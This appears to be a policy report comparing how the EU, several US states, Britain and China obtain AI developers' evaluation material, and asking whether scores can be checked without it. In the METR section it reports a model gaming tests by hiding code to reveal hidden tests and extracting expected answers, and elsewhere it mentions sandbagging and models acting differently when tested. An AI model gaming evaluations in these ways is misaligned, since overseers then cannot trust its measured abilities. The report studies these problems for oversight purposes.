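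SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for approving them by the start of 2028. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Once approved, they must report every year on their standards, methods and funding, with redactions allowed on much the same grounds as in SB 53. The state will learn how an auditor tests models, but not necessarily what any developer's tests contain. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, but they may have some reason to. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court can consider an audit that follows the recognised standards, though the audit does not settle the case.

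AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register with the same agency from 2029. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give the audited company a report and the documentation needed to show the basis of its findings, and must keep both for at least ten years. The auditor must also disclose any material gaps in its evidence or access. If a developer refused to show a harness that fell within the scope of the audit, the auditor should disclose the refusal in its report.

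The agency receives the auditor's standard procedure, which the auditor may redact to protect trade secrets, but it does not automatically receive the report. It can investigate a complaint against an auditor and obtain the information it reasonably needs to decide whether the auditor broke the rules. If it investigated a careless audit of the cyber evaluation, it could obtain the auditor's working papers and perhaps some of the 2,000 trajectories. Complaints against accountants are investigated by the state's accountancy board rather than the agency.

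### New York: a duty to keep test records that did not survive

New York came close to making developers preserve much of the evaluation package. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of the RAISE Act, would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind any assessment of a model, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed and for five years afterwards.

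A developer probably could not have met that standard for the cyber evaluation without keeping its tasks, scoring script and settings. It might have argued, though, that replicating a "procedure" means running a similar test, for which a full description would be enough.

The bill didn't expressly entitle the attorney general to see these records. It did let the attorney general request the unredacted safety protocol, which had to describe the testing procedure in detail, and the unredacted report of a yearly independent audit. The auditor would also have had access to unredacted material. The attorney general would still have known that the records existed and could have sought them in a lawsuit.

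New York's final law contains neither the duty to keep replicable records nor the audit. The amending text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole of the earlier article. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had complained that the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, and had agreed changes with the legislature that brought it into line with California's law.

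From 1 January 2027, New York will require much the same material as California. Large developers must publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They can make the same redactions as in California and must likewise keep the redacted text for five years. They must send summaries of internal-use assessments to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every quarter, unless the office agrees to another schedule. In California, the developer can choose a reasonable schedule itself. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million.

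The New York office may also make rules, and the law allows it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The law's list of examples, which includes information after an incident, is not exhaustive. The office might use this power to bring back a duty to keep or submit test records. A developer would object that legislators had just removed that duty. This objection seems strong against a general requirement, but it would be weaker against a rule that covered only the records of a test that had caused an incident.

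### Illinois: access for an auditor

The Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois became the first state with such a requirement when the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

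The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of advanced models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the auditor's access to materials is subject to reasonable security protocols. A developer could presumably require the auditor to read sensitive files on its premises, but it could not cite security to withhold them altogether.

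How much of the evaluation package is "reasonably necessary" depends on what the auditor has to establish. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Illinois law, but does not have to confirm that the cyber evaluation yields 15%. Still, the auditor can hardly check the commitments in the developer's framework without evidence. If the developer had promised to run every dangerous-capability test with its best scaffold and at least ten attempts per task, the auditor would need the harness settings and enough trajectories to see whether it did. If it had promised only to "conduct appropriate testing", a few internal memos might be enough, so a developer can narrow the audit by writing a vaguer framework.

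The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law gives the unredacted material to the auditor rather than to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* names as the responsible agency. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on reporting, retaining and publishing audit results. Officials may therefore learn what an auditor concluded without seeing the tasks or trajectories it used.

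Lawyers disagree about how well the three state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them harmonised enough to amount to a national standard in practice, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. Both are partly right about evaluation material, because a developer can write one set of summaries for all three states, but only Illinois requires it to give an auditor access to its files.

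### The US federal government

The United States has no general federal law requiring developers to report their dangerous-capability tests. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

CAISI, the federal testing centre, therefore relies on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on testing. The announced terms did not include access to the companies' own test data or harness code, and most of the results CAISI has published come from tests it ran itself. If a developer's score differs from its own, CAISI may not be able to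 explain why.

The Associated Press reports that six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee under the White House accord of September 2026. The auditor might see a good deal of evaluation material, but the accord is voluntary, so officials cannot use it to compel a company to hand anything over.

Federal agreements could reduce the information a state receives. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement counted as such a contract and required secrecy about the tests, a developer could argue that it need not summarise them for California. New York's original bill had a similar exception, but the final RAISE Act omits it.

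### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand models or test material. Developers give it access by agreement. It uses its own tasks and much of its own software, including an open-source harness called Inspect, so the institute, rather than the developer, often has a test to keep confidential.

Some developers have given the institute much more access than ordinary users get. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described work with the institute and CAISI on safeguards against misuse. Anthropic said it had provided prototype safeguards, internal documents about how its protections worked, and versions of its systems ranging from unprotected to fully protected. It also showed testers how their attempts to get past the safeguards were scored by its classifiers, which are programs that screen for harmful content. OpenAI said it had given similar help, including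 access to models without some of their usual safeguards.

This material mainly concerns the computing environment and elicitation parts of the evaluation package. In the invented cyber evaluation, the institute could run its own tasks on an unprotected version of the model to find out whether refusals had held down the developer's score of 15%. Without the developer's scoring script or the trajectories, it could not tell whether the script had rejected correct answers. If the institute got a much higher score than the developer, it would have good reason to ask for both, but the developer could refuse.

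British law does not require developers to disclose their safety evaluations, so it has no list of permitted redactions. The institute and each developer agree on what the developer may withhold. This voluntary arrangement has helped the institute test some models early, such as Anthropic's Mythos, but a developer can disclose less next time without breaking the law.

### China

China is the clearest existing example of a country that requires developers to give test data to the authorities. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, they apply before launch to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

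The filing form requires providers to attach their set of evaluation questions, which the Measures themselves do not mention. Providers also attach a safety assessment, their user agreement, their rules for labelling training data and a list of blocked keywords. The regulator therefore receives the questions at the outset, without having to show that it needs them to settle a particular doubt.

China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document in February 2024 that calls for at least 2,000 questions to test what a model generates, covering 31 kinds of risk. Providers also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of the former and no more than 5% of a sample of the latter. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

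Officials who have the questions can put them to the chatbot and compare its answers with the provider's assessment. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were also testing models with their own questions. A chatbot test needs little besides the questions, since there is no network to build or scaffold to run. The questions alone would be far less useful for the invented cyber tasks, because an official repeating the test would also need the target machines and the harness.

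The 31 risks concern matters such as political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. Testing for them does not show whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a power company. China's practice therefore shows that a regulator can collect test sets routinely, but not that developers could hand over their most hazardous tasks as easily. Leaks would also do less harm to these question sets than to a carefully built cyber test, because providers can easily write new questions. The 2024 document advises providers to update their sets at least once a month.

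Chinese authorities can ask for more when they inspect a service. Under the Measures, providers must explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work, and must supply the necessary technical and data support. That wording might cover harness code or records of test runs, but it does not name either. The Measures do not apply to models not offered to the public in China, so they give the regulator no clear right to see the tests of an unreleased model.

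### The regimes compared

The table lists what an authority or, in Illinois, an auditor receives. "Summary" means the developer largely decides how much detail to give.

| Regime | Test data | Harness code | Method and scoring rules | Computing environment | Elicitation techniques | Trajectories | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Code and AI Act | Description and samples; more if necessary to assess compliance | If necessary to assess compliance | Detailed description | Description; more if necessary to assess compliance | Description; more if necessary to assess compliance | At least five per evaluation from signatories; more on request | In Model Reports, only where national security law requires them |
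| California | No | No | Summary | No specific duty | No specific duty | No | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws |
| New York, from 2027 | No | No | Summary | No specific duty | No specific duty | No, unless new rules require them | As in California |
| Illinois, auditor from 2028 | If reasonably necessary for the audit | If reasonably necessary for the audit | Yes, as far as the audit requires | If reasonably necessary for the audit | If reasonably necessary for the audit | If reasonably necessary for the audit | None from the auditor in published documents |
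| US federal government | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | New ones from its own tests | Set by agreement |
| Britain | By agreement; mostly uses its own | By agreement; mostly uses its own | By agreement | Some details of safeguards, by agreement | Versions with fewer safeguards, by agreement | New ones from its own tests | Set by agreement |
| China | Yes, the provider's question sets | Possibly on inspection | Safety assessment | Possibly on inspection | No specific duty | Possibly on inspection | No specific grounds in the Measures |

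## Three views on how much a regulator should hold

China's internet regulator collects test questions from the start, California gets summaries, and an auditor in Illinois may read files that officials never see. These arrangements reflect three views of how much a regulator should hold. Full transfer gives the regulator a working copy of the evaluation package to keep. Description on request gives it results and descriptions, and underlying material only for a stated reason. Inspection without transfer lets the regulator or a trusted outsider examine or run the package where the developer keeps it.

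People argued over these options in 2026, when the European Commission drafted its regulation on evaluating models and fining their providers. The Commission invited comments from 12 March to 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The draft let the Commission ask for source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and everything a provider's own employees could access. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that the draft also let the Commission make a provider "disable and remove" any logs of its visit.

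Respondents included trade associations, actuaries and a safety non-profit. They argued about access to models and hardly mentioned the developers' own test data or harnesses, so some of their arguments apply better than others to an evaluation package.

### Full transfer

A regulator that can't rerun a test has to trust the company it supervises. In the invented cyber evaluation, the AI Office would have to accept that a score of 15% was the best the developer could get from the model. If the Office had the 200 tasks, the harness and access to the model, its staff could run the test themselves, allow more time per attempt, and see whether the score rose.

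Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute comes closest to defending this view. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the draft's broad access because some risks do not show up when testers can only send prompts and read the answers. His example is METR's preliminary test of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by a model) and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk also thinks a written list of access types will spare the Commission long legal battles over what it may ask for.

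He wants the Commission to see each model before and after the developer adds safeguards, so that the safeguards do not hide what the model can do. He also wants longer evaluations for riskier models, partly because evaluators now have to design tests for models that may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Citing the researcher Meredith Whittaker, Uuk also warns that regulators lose some independence when they rely on a few companies for data, computing power and expertise. A regulator with its own copy of the tests would rely on those companies a little less.

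The AI Office could also compare developers. Suppose one company reports a success rate of 15% and another reports 40%, each on its own tasks and with its own scaffold. The Office can't tell from those figures which model is better at breaking into computers. If it held both packages, it could run both sets of tasks on both models. Campos (2025), whose organisation SaferAI rates developers' safety frameworks, complains in *The EU Code of Practice* that before the Code, companies picked different practices and risks to cover, so no company was better than the rest on everything.

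If the AI Office kept a copy of the 200 tasks, it could also give them to next year's model even if the developer had rewritten or retired the test. By Campos's account, Anthropic changed the definition of one of its security levels ten days before it released Claude Opus 4, so that the level no longer covered threats from insiders. The company said it had revised its view of the threat, and Campos suspects that the original standard had also proved too hard to meet in time. That change concerned the protection of weights, but a developer could change or drop a test just as easily.

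Uuk asks only for access, which the Commission could use on the developer's own machines, and never asks it to keep anything. The case for a permanent copy therefore rests mostly on comparison and on changes of mind. A copy of the tests alone would not be enough for every purpose. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who want to replicate a run need continued access to the same version of the model, even after a newer one replaces it. The AI Office would need the developer to keep the old model available unless it held the weights as well.

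Uuk accepts that the Commission should remove legitimate trade secrets from the summaries he wants it to publish. He also admits that very few qualified people work outside the industry, so until August 2028 he would let the Commission appoint experts who had come straight from AI companies, as long as they had no current ties to any provider. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert. Experts would have to declare three years of past interests and wait 12 months after their appointment before joining a provider.

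These rules deal with bias better than with leaks. An engineer who leaves one developer, reads a rival's scaffold while working for the Commission, and returns to industry a year later will still remember how the scaffold works.

### Description on request

People who favour description on request start from the developer's duty to show that its model is safe enough. They think the developer should test the model and explain the tests, and the regulator should judge the explanation. Campos similarly describes the Code as setting goals, leaving companies a good deal of freedom in how they reach them, and having someone verify that they did. In the cyber evaluation, a vague account of the scaffold would count against the developer, and the AI Office would ask for the harness only if it had a particular reason to doubt the score.

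CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, wants the Commission to start with documents, use the model through a programming interface if those are insufficient, and ask for source code or weights only as a last resort. It bases this order on Article 92, which puts requests for information before evaluations of compliance, and on Article 78, which lets authorities request only data that is strictly necessary for their work.

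BSA (2026), which represents business software companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, would require the Commission to hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards before making any request for access. BSA thinks this might make deeper access unnecessary.

AI & Partners, a business association based in the Netherlands, made a more specific complaint, calling employee-level access "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", PPC Land reports. This criticism seems fair if the Commission uses employees' access as its standard. A company that lets hundreds of engineers open its evaluation files would have to show the Commission more than a company that restricts them to a small team, even if their models were equally dangerous.

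BSA mainly worries that each additional holder of a file adds to the risk of theft. It argues that governments contradict themselves when they tell developers to guard their weights closely and then demand access to them. It cites a catalogue by the research organisation RAND of 38 ways to attack weights. It also fears the precedent, because governments with weaker security or hostile intentions could then make the same demand.

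The argument about theft is weaker for most tests than for weights. Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain the model for any purpose, while someone who takes the 200 tasks gets only the tasks and whatever dangerous detail they contain. The argument about precedent applies to both. If the EU can require a developer to hand over its cyber tests, other governments may demand the same.

CCIA Europe also objected that the draft could expose source code and trade secrets held by the Commission, because a provider that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence against it. Full transfer could make this worse. If the Commission used one developer's 200 tasks to show that another developer's testing was poor, the second developer's lawyers and technical experts might ask to see those tasks.

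A developer may also worry that sharing details of its testing would weaken its incentive to invest in it. The AI Office influences what all developers must do, and Campos expects it to periodically revise what counts as the state of the art. If one developer spent a year improving its elicitation and sent the AI Office the details, the AI Office might then expect every developer to do the same. Rivals would get some of the benefit of that work without having done it, and the developer might invest less next time. The AI Office could limit this effect by telling rivals what standard to reach without telling them how. Neither CCIA Europe nor BSA uses this argument, perhaps because each has some members that would gain from such sharing and others that would lose.

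Similar disputes arose over drafts of the Code. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warns that detailed documentation could reveal trade secrets and hazardous information. It argues that reports every six months would take engineers away from safety work, and it opposes "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators. The final Code is less strict about both the reports and the access.

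A contributor to the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2025) objected to making outside evaluators compulsory at all, arguing that the Act requires providers to test their models adversarially but not to bring in outsiders. The Code largely kept the requirement. The objection would not apply to the Commission's own evaluations, which the Act expressly allows.

Under description on request, a regulator can rely on a developer's descriptions only if the developer has to prove its claims. But in its comments on copyright, the position paper asks for commitments that help companies set up suitable policies "rather than proactively proving, compliance". If a company keeps its files and also avoids the burden of proof, the regulator has very little to rely on.

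In other respects the trade associations concede a good deal, and their proposals are already close to inspection without transfer. CCIA Europe suggests controlled environments in which the Commission could test a model confidentially. BSA says the AI Office could achieve all its aims through a controlled interface with an audit trail, joint testing, or secure environments in which the developer keeps custody.

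### Inspection without transfer

If officials can run the 200 tasks, change the settings and read all 2,000 trajectories, it may not matter whose computers hold the files. Officials need a reliable check, and a developer that keeps its files should have less reason to resist one.

Charnock and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach, though they write about outside evaluators rather than regulators. Evaluators with deeper access are more likely to find dangerous abilities that the developer missed and less likely to raise false alarms, which benefits the developer. It is also harder for a developer to publish only its best runs when someone else can repeat them. Charnock and colleagues recommend "structured access", in which evaluators study a model's inner workings through a controlled interface without receiving its weights.

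How deeply evaluators examine a model would depend on the risk. For a minor update or a low-risk model, they might only send prompts and receive minimal information. For a model much more capable than the previous one, they would also get substantial information about it and limited access to its internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to words. When a release decision depends on the results, they might examine the model's internal calculations in full, fine-tune it and receive comprehensive information. If the developer in the example used the score of 15% to justify releasing its model, the model would fall into this last group.

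The safeguards Charnock and colleagues mention include temporary accounts, limits on what each evaluator can open, escorts and on-site reading rooms. They say that other industries use these arrangements routinely, and cite documents from bank and medicines regulators.

Some people who use AI models at work also want scrutiny without full disclosure. Actuaries are responsible for their insurance and pension calculations even when they use an AI model. In its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026), the Actuarial Association of Europe supports the Commission's evaluations but asks it to consider explainable-AI methods, which help people understand why a model produced a particular output. The association thinks experts could use these methods to assess a model without seeing everything its owner wants to keep private.

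When inspectors work on the developer's machines, the developer can watch them, which is why the power to switch off logging caused so much argument. Uuk supports the power because a provider that could follow the Commission's tests might change the model's behaviour in response. BSA replies that without logs a company cannot verify that inspectors used their access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe adds that the Act requires providers to protect these models from cyberattack, and that other regulators may require the logs.

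The Actuarial Association of Europe warns that the Commission may struggle to justify any measure it later takes against the provider if no record exists of what its experts did. This seems the best argument for keeping some kind of log, though the provider need not be able to read it during the evaluation. BSA proposes that the two sides agree on a logging protocol. The dispute would hardly arise under full transfer, because the regulator would run the tests on its own machines and keep its own records.

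Charnock and colleagues admit that evaluators could leak what they see, but think this unlikely. Developers would also need staff to set up the safeguards and supervise the visits, and some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too inefficient for large computations. They argue that developers gain enough from outside evaluations to outweigh these drawbacks. That may persuade a company that invites evaluators in, but a company under investigation has less to gain from helping the inspectors.

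### What the consultation changed

The European Commission adopted the final regulation on 20 July 2026. It gave no reasons for its changes, so we cannot be sure which response led to which change, but the final text clearly matches some requests more closely than others.

| Point | March draft | What respondents wanted | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on access | A broad list of access types | Only necessary and proportionate access | Access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
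| Source code, weights and employee-level access | Included | Trade associations: remove them or treat them as a last resort | Still included |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Commission may have them disabled and removed | Trade associations: drop this power; actuaries: keep an audit trail | Commission may have them disabled |
| Experts' interests | No declaration required | Public declarations | Declaration required |
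| Provider's view of an expert | No formal right to object | A right to object | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks | At least 21 days |
| Sharing data in real time | Commission decides the method | Consult the provider first | Commission may invite proposals first |
| Interim measures before proceedings open | Included | Trade association: remove them; Future of Life Institute: extend them | Still included |

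The trade associations won some procedural concessions, but the Commission kept the types of access they most wanted to remove. The new limit is also weaker than the necessity test they proposed, because access to source code can be appropriate to an evaluation even if the Commission could manage without it. A provider could still rely on the Act's rule about strictly necessary data, which the final regulation expressly applies to outside experts.

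On timing, the Commission chose 21 days, midway between the 14 days it had proposed and the four weeks CCIA Europe had requested. The draft had required providers to give access in a "timely and effective manner", according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final regulation requires every decision on access to set a deadline, as CCIA Europe wanted, which tells providers how long they have but also makes it clearer when they are late.

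The rules on experts changed the most, probably because both sides wanted them stricter. Uuk was mainly worried about bias, and CCIA Europe about leaks. Besides requiring a declaration of interest, the Commission must now assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. The draft only required it to take those arrangements into account. The Commission may dismiss an expert who loses independence or fails to protect confidential information. A provider that wants an expert dismissed must "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. The Commission can still appoint members of its scientific panel directly, which CCIA Europe had opposed.

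Uuk did not get everything he asked for either. The final regulation does not require the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations, and it has no procedure for civil society groups to submit evidence. It also does not mention versions of a model without safeguards, although the Commission could argue that they count as "elements" of the model that providers must make accessible.

None of the changes commits the Commission to one view. It can ask for access without first holding the dialogue that BSA wanted. "Access to model weights" could mean receiving a copy or working with the weights on the developer's servers, so the Commission can choose between the two in each case, provided that its choice suits the aims of the evaluation.

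### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions:

- **Can a regulator check a result without the material behind it?** Supporters of description on request think that it usually can, and that it can ask for more when it can't. Supporters of full transfer think that it will often not know what to ask for.
- **Does the law keep the material secret once the regulator has it?** A developer has less reason to refuse a transfer if officials, experts and rival companies' lawyers cannot pass on what they see.
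- **How likely is a leak, and what would it cost?** The answer may be different for a set of chatbot questions, a valuable scaffold and a working attack on hospital software.
- **Can inspection replace transfer?** If officials can learn as much on the developer's machines as on their own, they have little reason to keep a copy.

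## Whether a result can be checked without the material behind it

In several recent cases, someone examined the material behind a published score and reported what was wrong. These cases help to show when a regulator can rely on a written description. Most concern puzzles, programming or mathematics, because developers publish much less about their tests of dangerous capabilities. But those tests have the same parts, and there is little reason to think they contain fewer mistakes.

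### The harness

ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out without instructions. In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it wrote between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long conversations. The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings, but that explains very little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

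A written description would have helped only partly here. ARC Prize describes each harness in a sentence, and a careful reader would expect the Provider Adapter to produce higher scores, but nobody could have worked out from those descriptions that the difference would be 36 points rather than three. Readers also lose track of such descriptions. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage made the same comparison.

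A more serious difficulty is that the person who writes the description may not know which settings matter. In July, Sol had scored only 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI's staff read some of its attempts, the model looked slow and rather dim. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they then examined the harness and found that it discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra found an even larger gain.

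The trajectories alone had suggested the wrong cause. In the invented cyber evaluation, a harness that discarded the model's reasoning would make many of the 1,700 failures look like a lack of skill, and a developer could honestly describe its agent as "able to run commands and read the output" without mentioning the fault. An engineer with the code could find the setting responsible, and one who could also run the code could measure how much it had lowered the model's score. Written questions work quite well for mistakes that are already known, so the AI Office could now ask every developer whether its harness keeps the model's reasoning.

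### The scoring rules

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026 and estimated its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

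METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement.

METR's written account is enough to show that the result is shaky, because it gives the rule METR used, the alternatives and the intervals. Readers would need the trajectories only to check whether METR had labelled the right attempts as cheating. But if a developer had published only the 11.3 hours and a brief note that it "excluded invalid successes", readers would not have known that another defensible rule produced a figure more than 20 times as high.

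The choice of rule matters much less in some tests. Suppose that 60 of the 300 successes in the cyber evaluation came from reading the file that the testers forgot to lock. The success rate is 15% if those attempts count as successes, 12% if they count as failures, and 12.4% if the developer leaves them out. METR's range was so wide partly because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most useful for estimating the horizon. A regulator could reasonably ask every developer for its score under each rule. The developer could answer in a few lines without revealing anything about the tasks or the scaffold.

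### The test data

Written descriptions are least useful when the test data are faulty, because the people who write them usually don't know about the faults.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI chose the problems in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

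In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned. One test accepted a solution only if it contained a function named "get_annotation", so a model could fix the bug and still fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem had not asked for. OpenAI had picked problems that a model had difficulty solving, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole set. Even if the other 362 problems were perfect, 16% of the set would be faulty.

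OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these tasks broken. Human engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. The two groups disagreed most about tests that checked too little and so let incomplete work pass.

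*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the same set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", so the figures may be compatible. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records. Whether a task is broken is partly a matter of judgement, so a regulator that disagreed with a developer would have to look at the task itself.

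The reviewers needed most of an evaluation package to reach their verdicts. The engineers had the problem, the hidden tests and a correct solution, and could consult the models' attempts. The AI agents also had the project's code and a working copy of its environment, so they could run the tests.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is an even better example because its published description is unusually complete. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* prints the full prompt, the token limit and the software versions, and links to the code. But Epoch keeps almost all the problems private. In June 2026 it announced that it had found errors in 42% of the problems, and it corrected 135 and removed 12. Nobody could have found these errors from the published description.

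Epoch also took a long time to discover how many problems had errors. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that mathematicians had rechecked a random sample of problems and found errors in about one in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later put the known uncorrected errors at 2% and used 10% as a cautious estimate. The larger number emerged only after an AI-assisted review, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026. Epoch added problems between 2024 and 2026, so the early and late figures don't describe exactly the same set, but the additions are unlikely to contain nearly all the errors.

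This slightly weakens the case for full transfer. A regulator that received the 200 cyber tasks but did not examine them would learn nothing about their quality, and even a careful expert might miss most of the faults. The regulator would need people, and probably AI models, to work through each task.

In a cyber evaluation, faults of this kind also tend to make a model look safer than it is, because a test that rejects correct solutions understates the model's ability. If 20 of the 200 tasks were impossible as written, the model's success rate on the remaining 180 would be 16.7% rather than 15%. If 84 were impossible, the same share that Epoch had to correct or remove, the rate on the rest would be about 26%.

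### Elicitation

Even if a developer describes everything it did to draw out a model's abilities, a regulator may still not know how much better the model could have done. Recent measurements suggest that the gap between measured and achievable performance can be very large in cyber tests.

A result depends heavily on how long the developer lets the model work. Testers usually limit this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, another evaluator, set much higher limits than usual on their private cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In the invented evaluation, the same share would be 16 tasks that a developer using the lower limit would record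 as beyond the model.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the same effect as time horizons, this time for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to mathematics, medicine, programming and general knowledge in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They also let models submit repeated answers and, in some runs, told them whether each answer was correct. For fine-tuning, the most useful measurements come from OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. Before its release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to be as dangerous as they could, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

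| Change | Test | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | Cyber tasks, most capable models | Time horizon up from about 2 hours to 14 hours | AISI |
| Limit raised from 1 million to 10 million tokens | FrontierMath | Average gain of 11.7 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Limit raised from 16 million to 30 million tokens | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain of 0.3 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
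| Limit raised from 16,000 to 10 million tokens | HealthBench, a set of medical conversations | Average gain of 0.3 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Training to remove refusals and improve biology skills | Written questions about biological threats | From 0, because the model refused, to above the human expert baseline | Wallace and colleagues |
| Several copies of the model vote on an answer | Two biology tests | No improvement | Wallace and colleagues |

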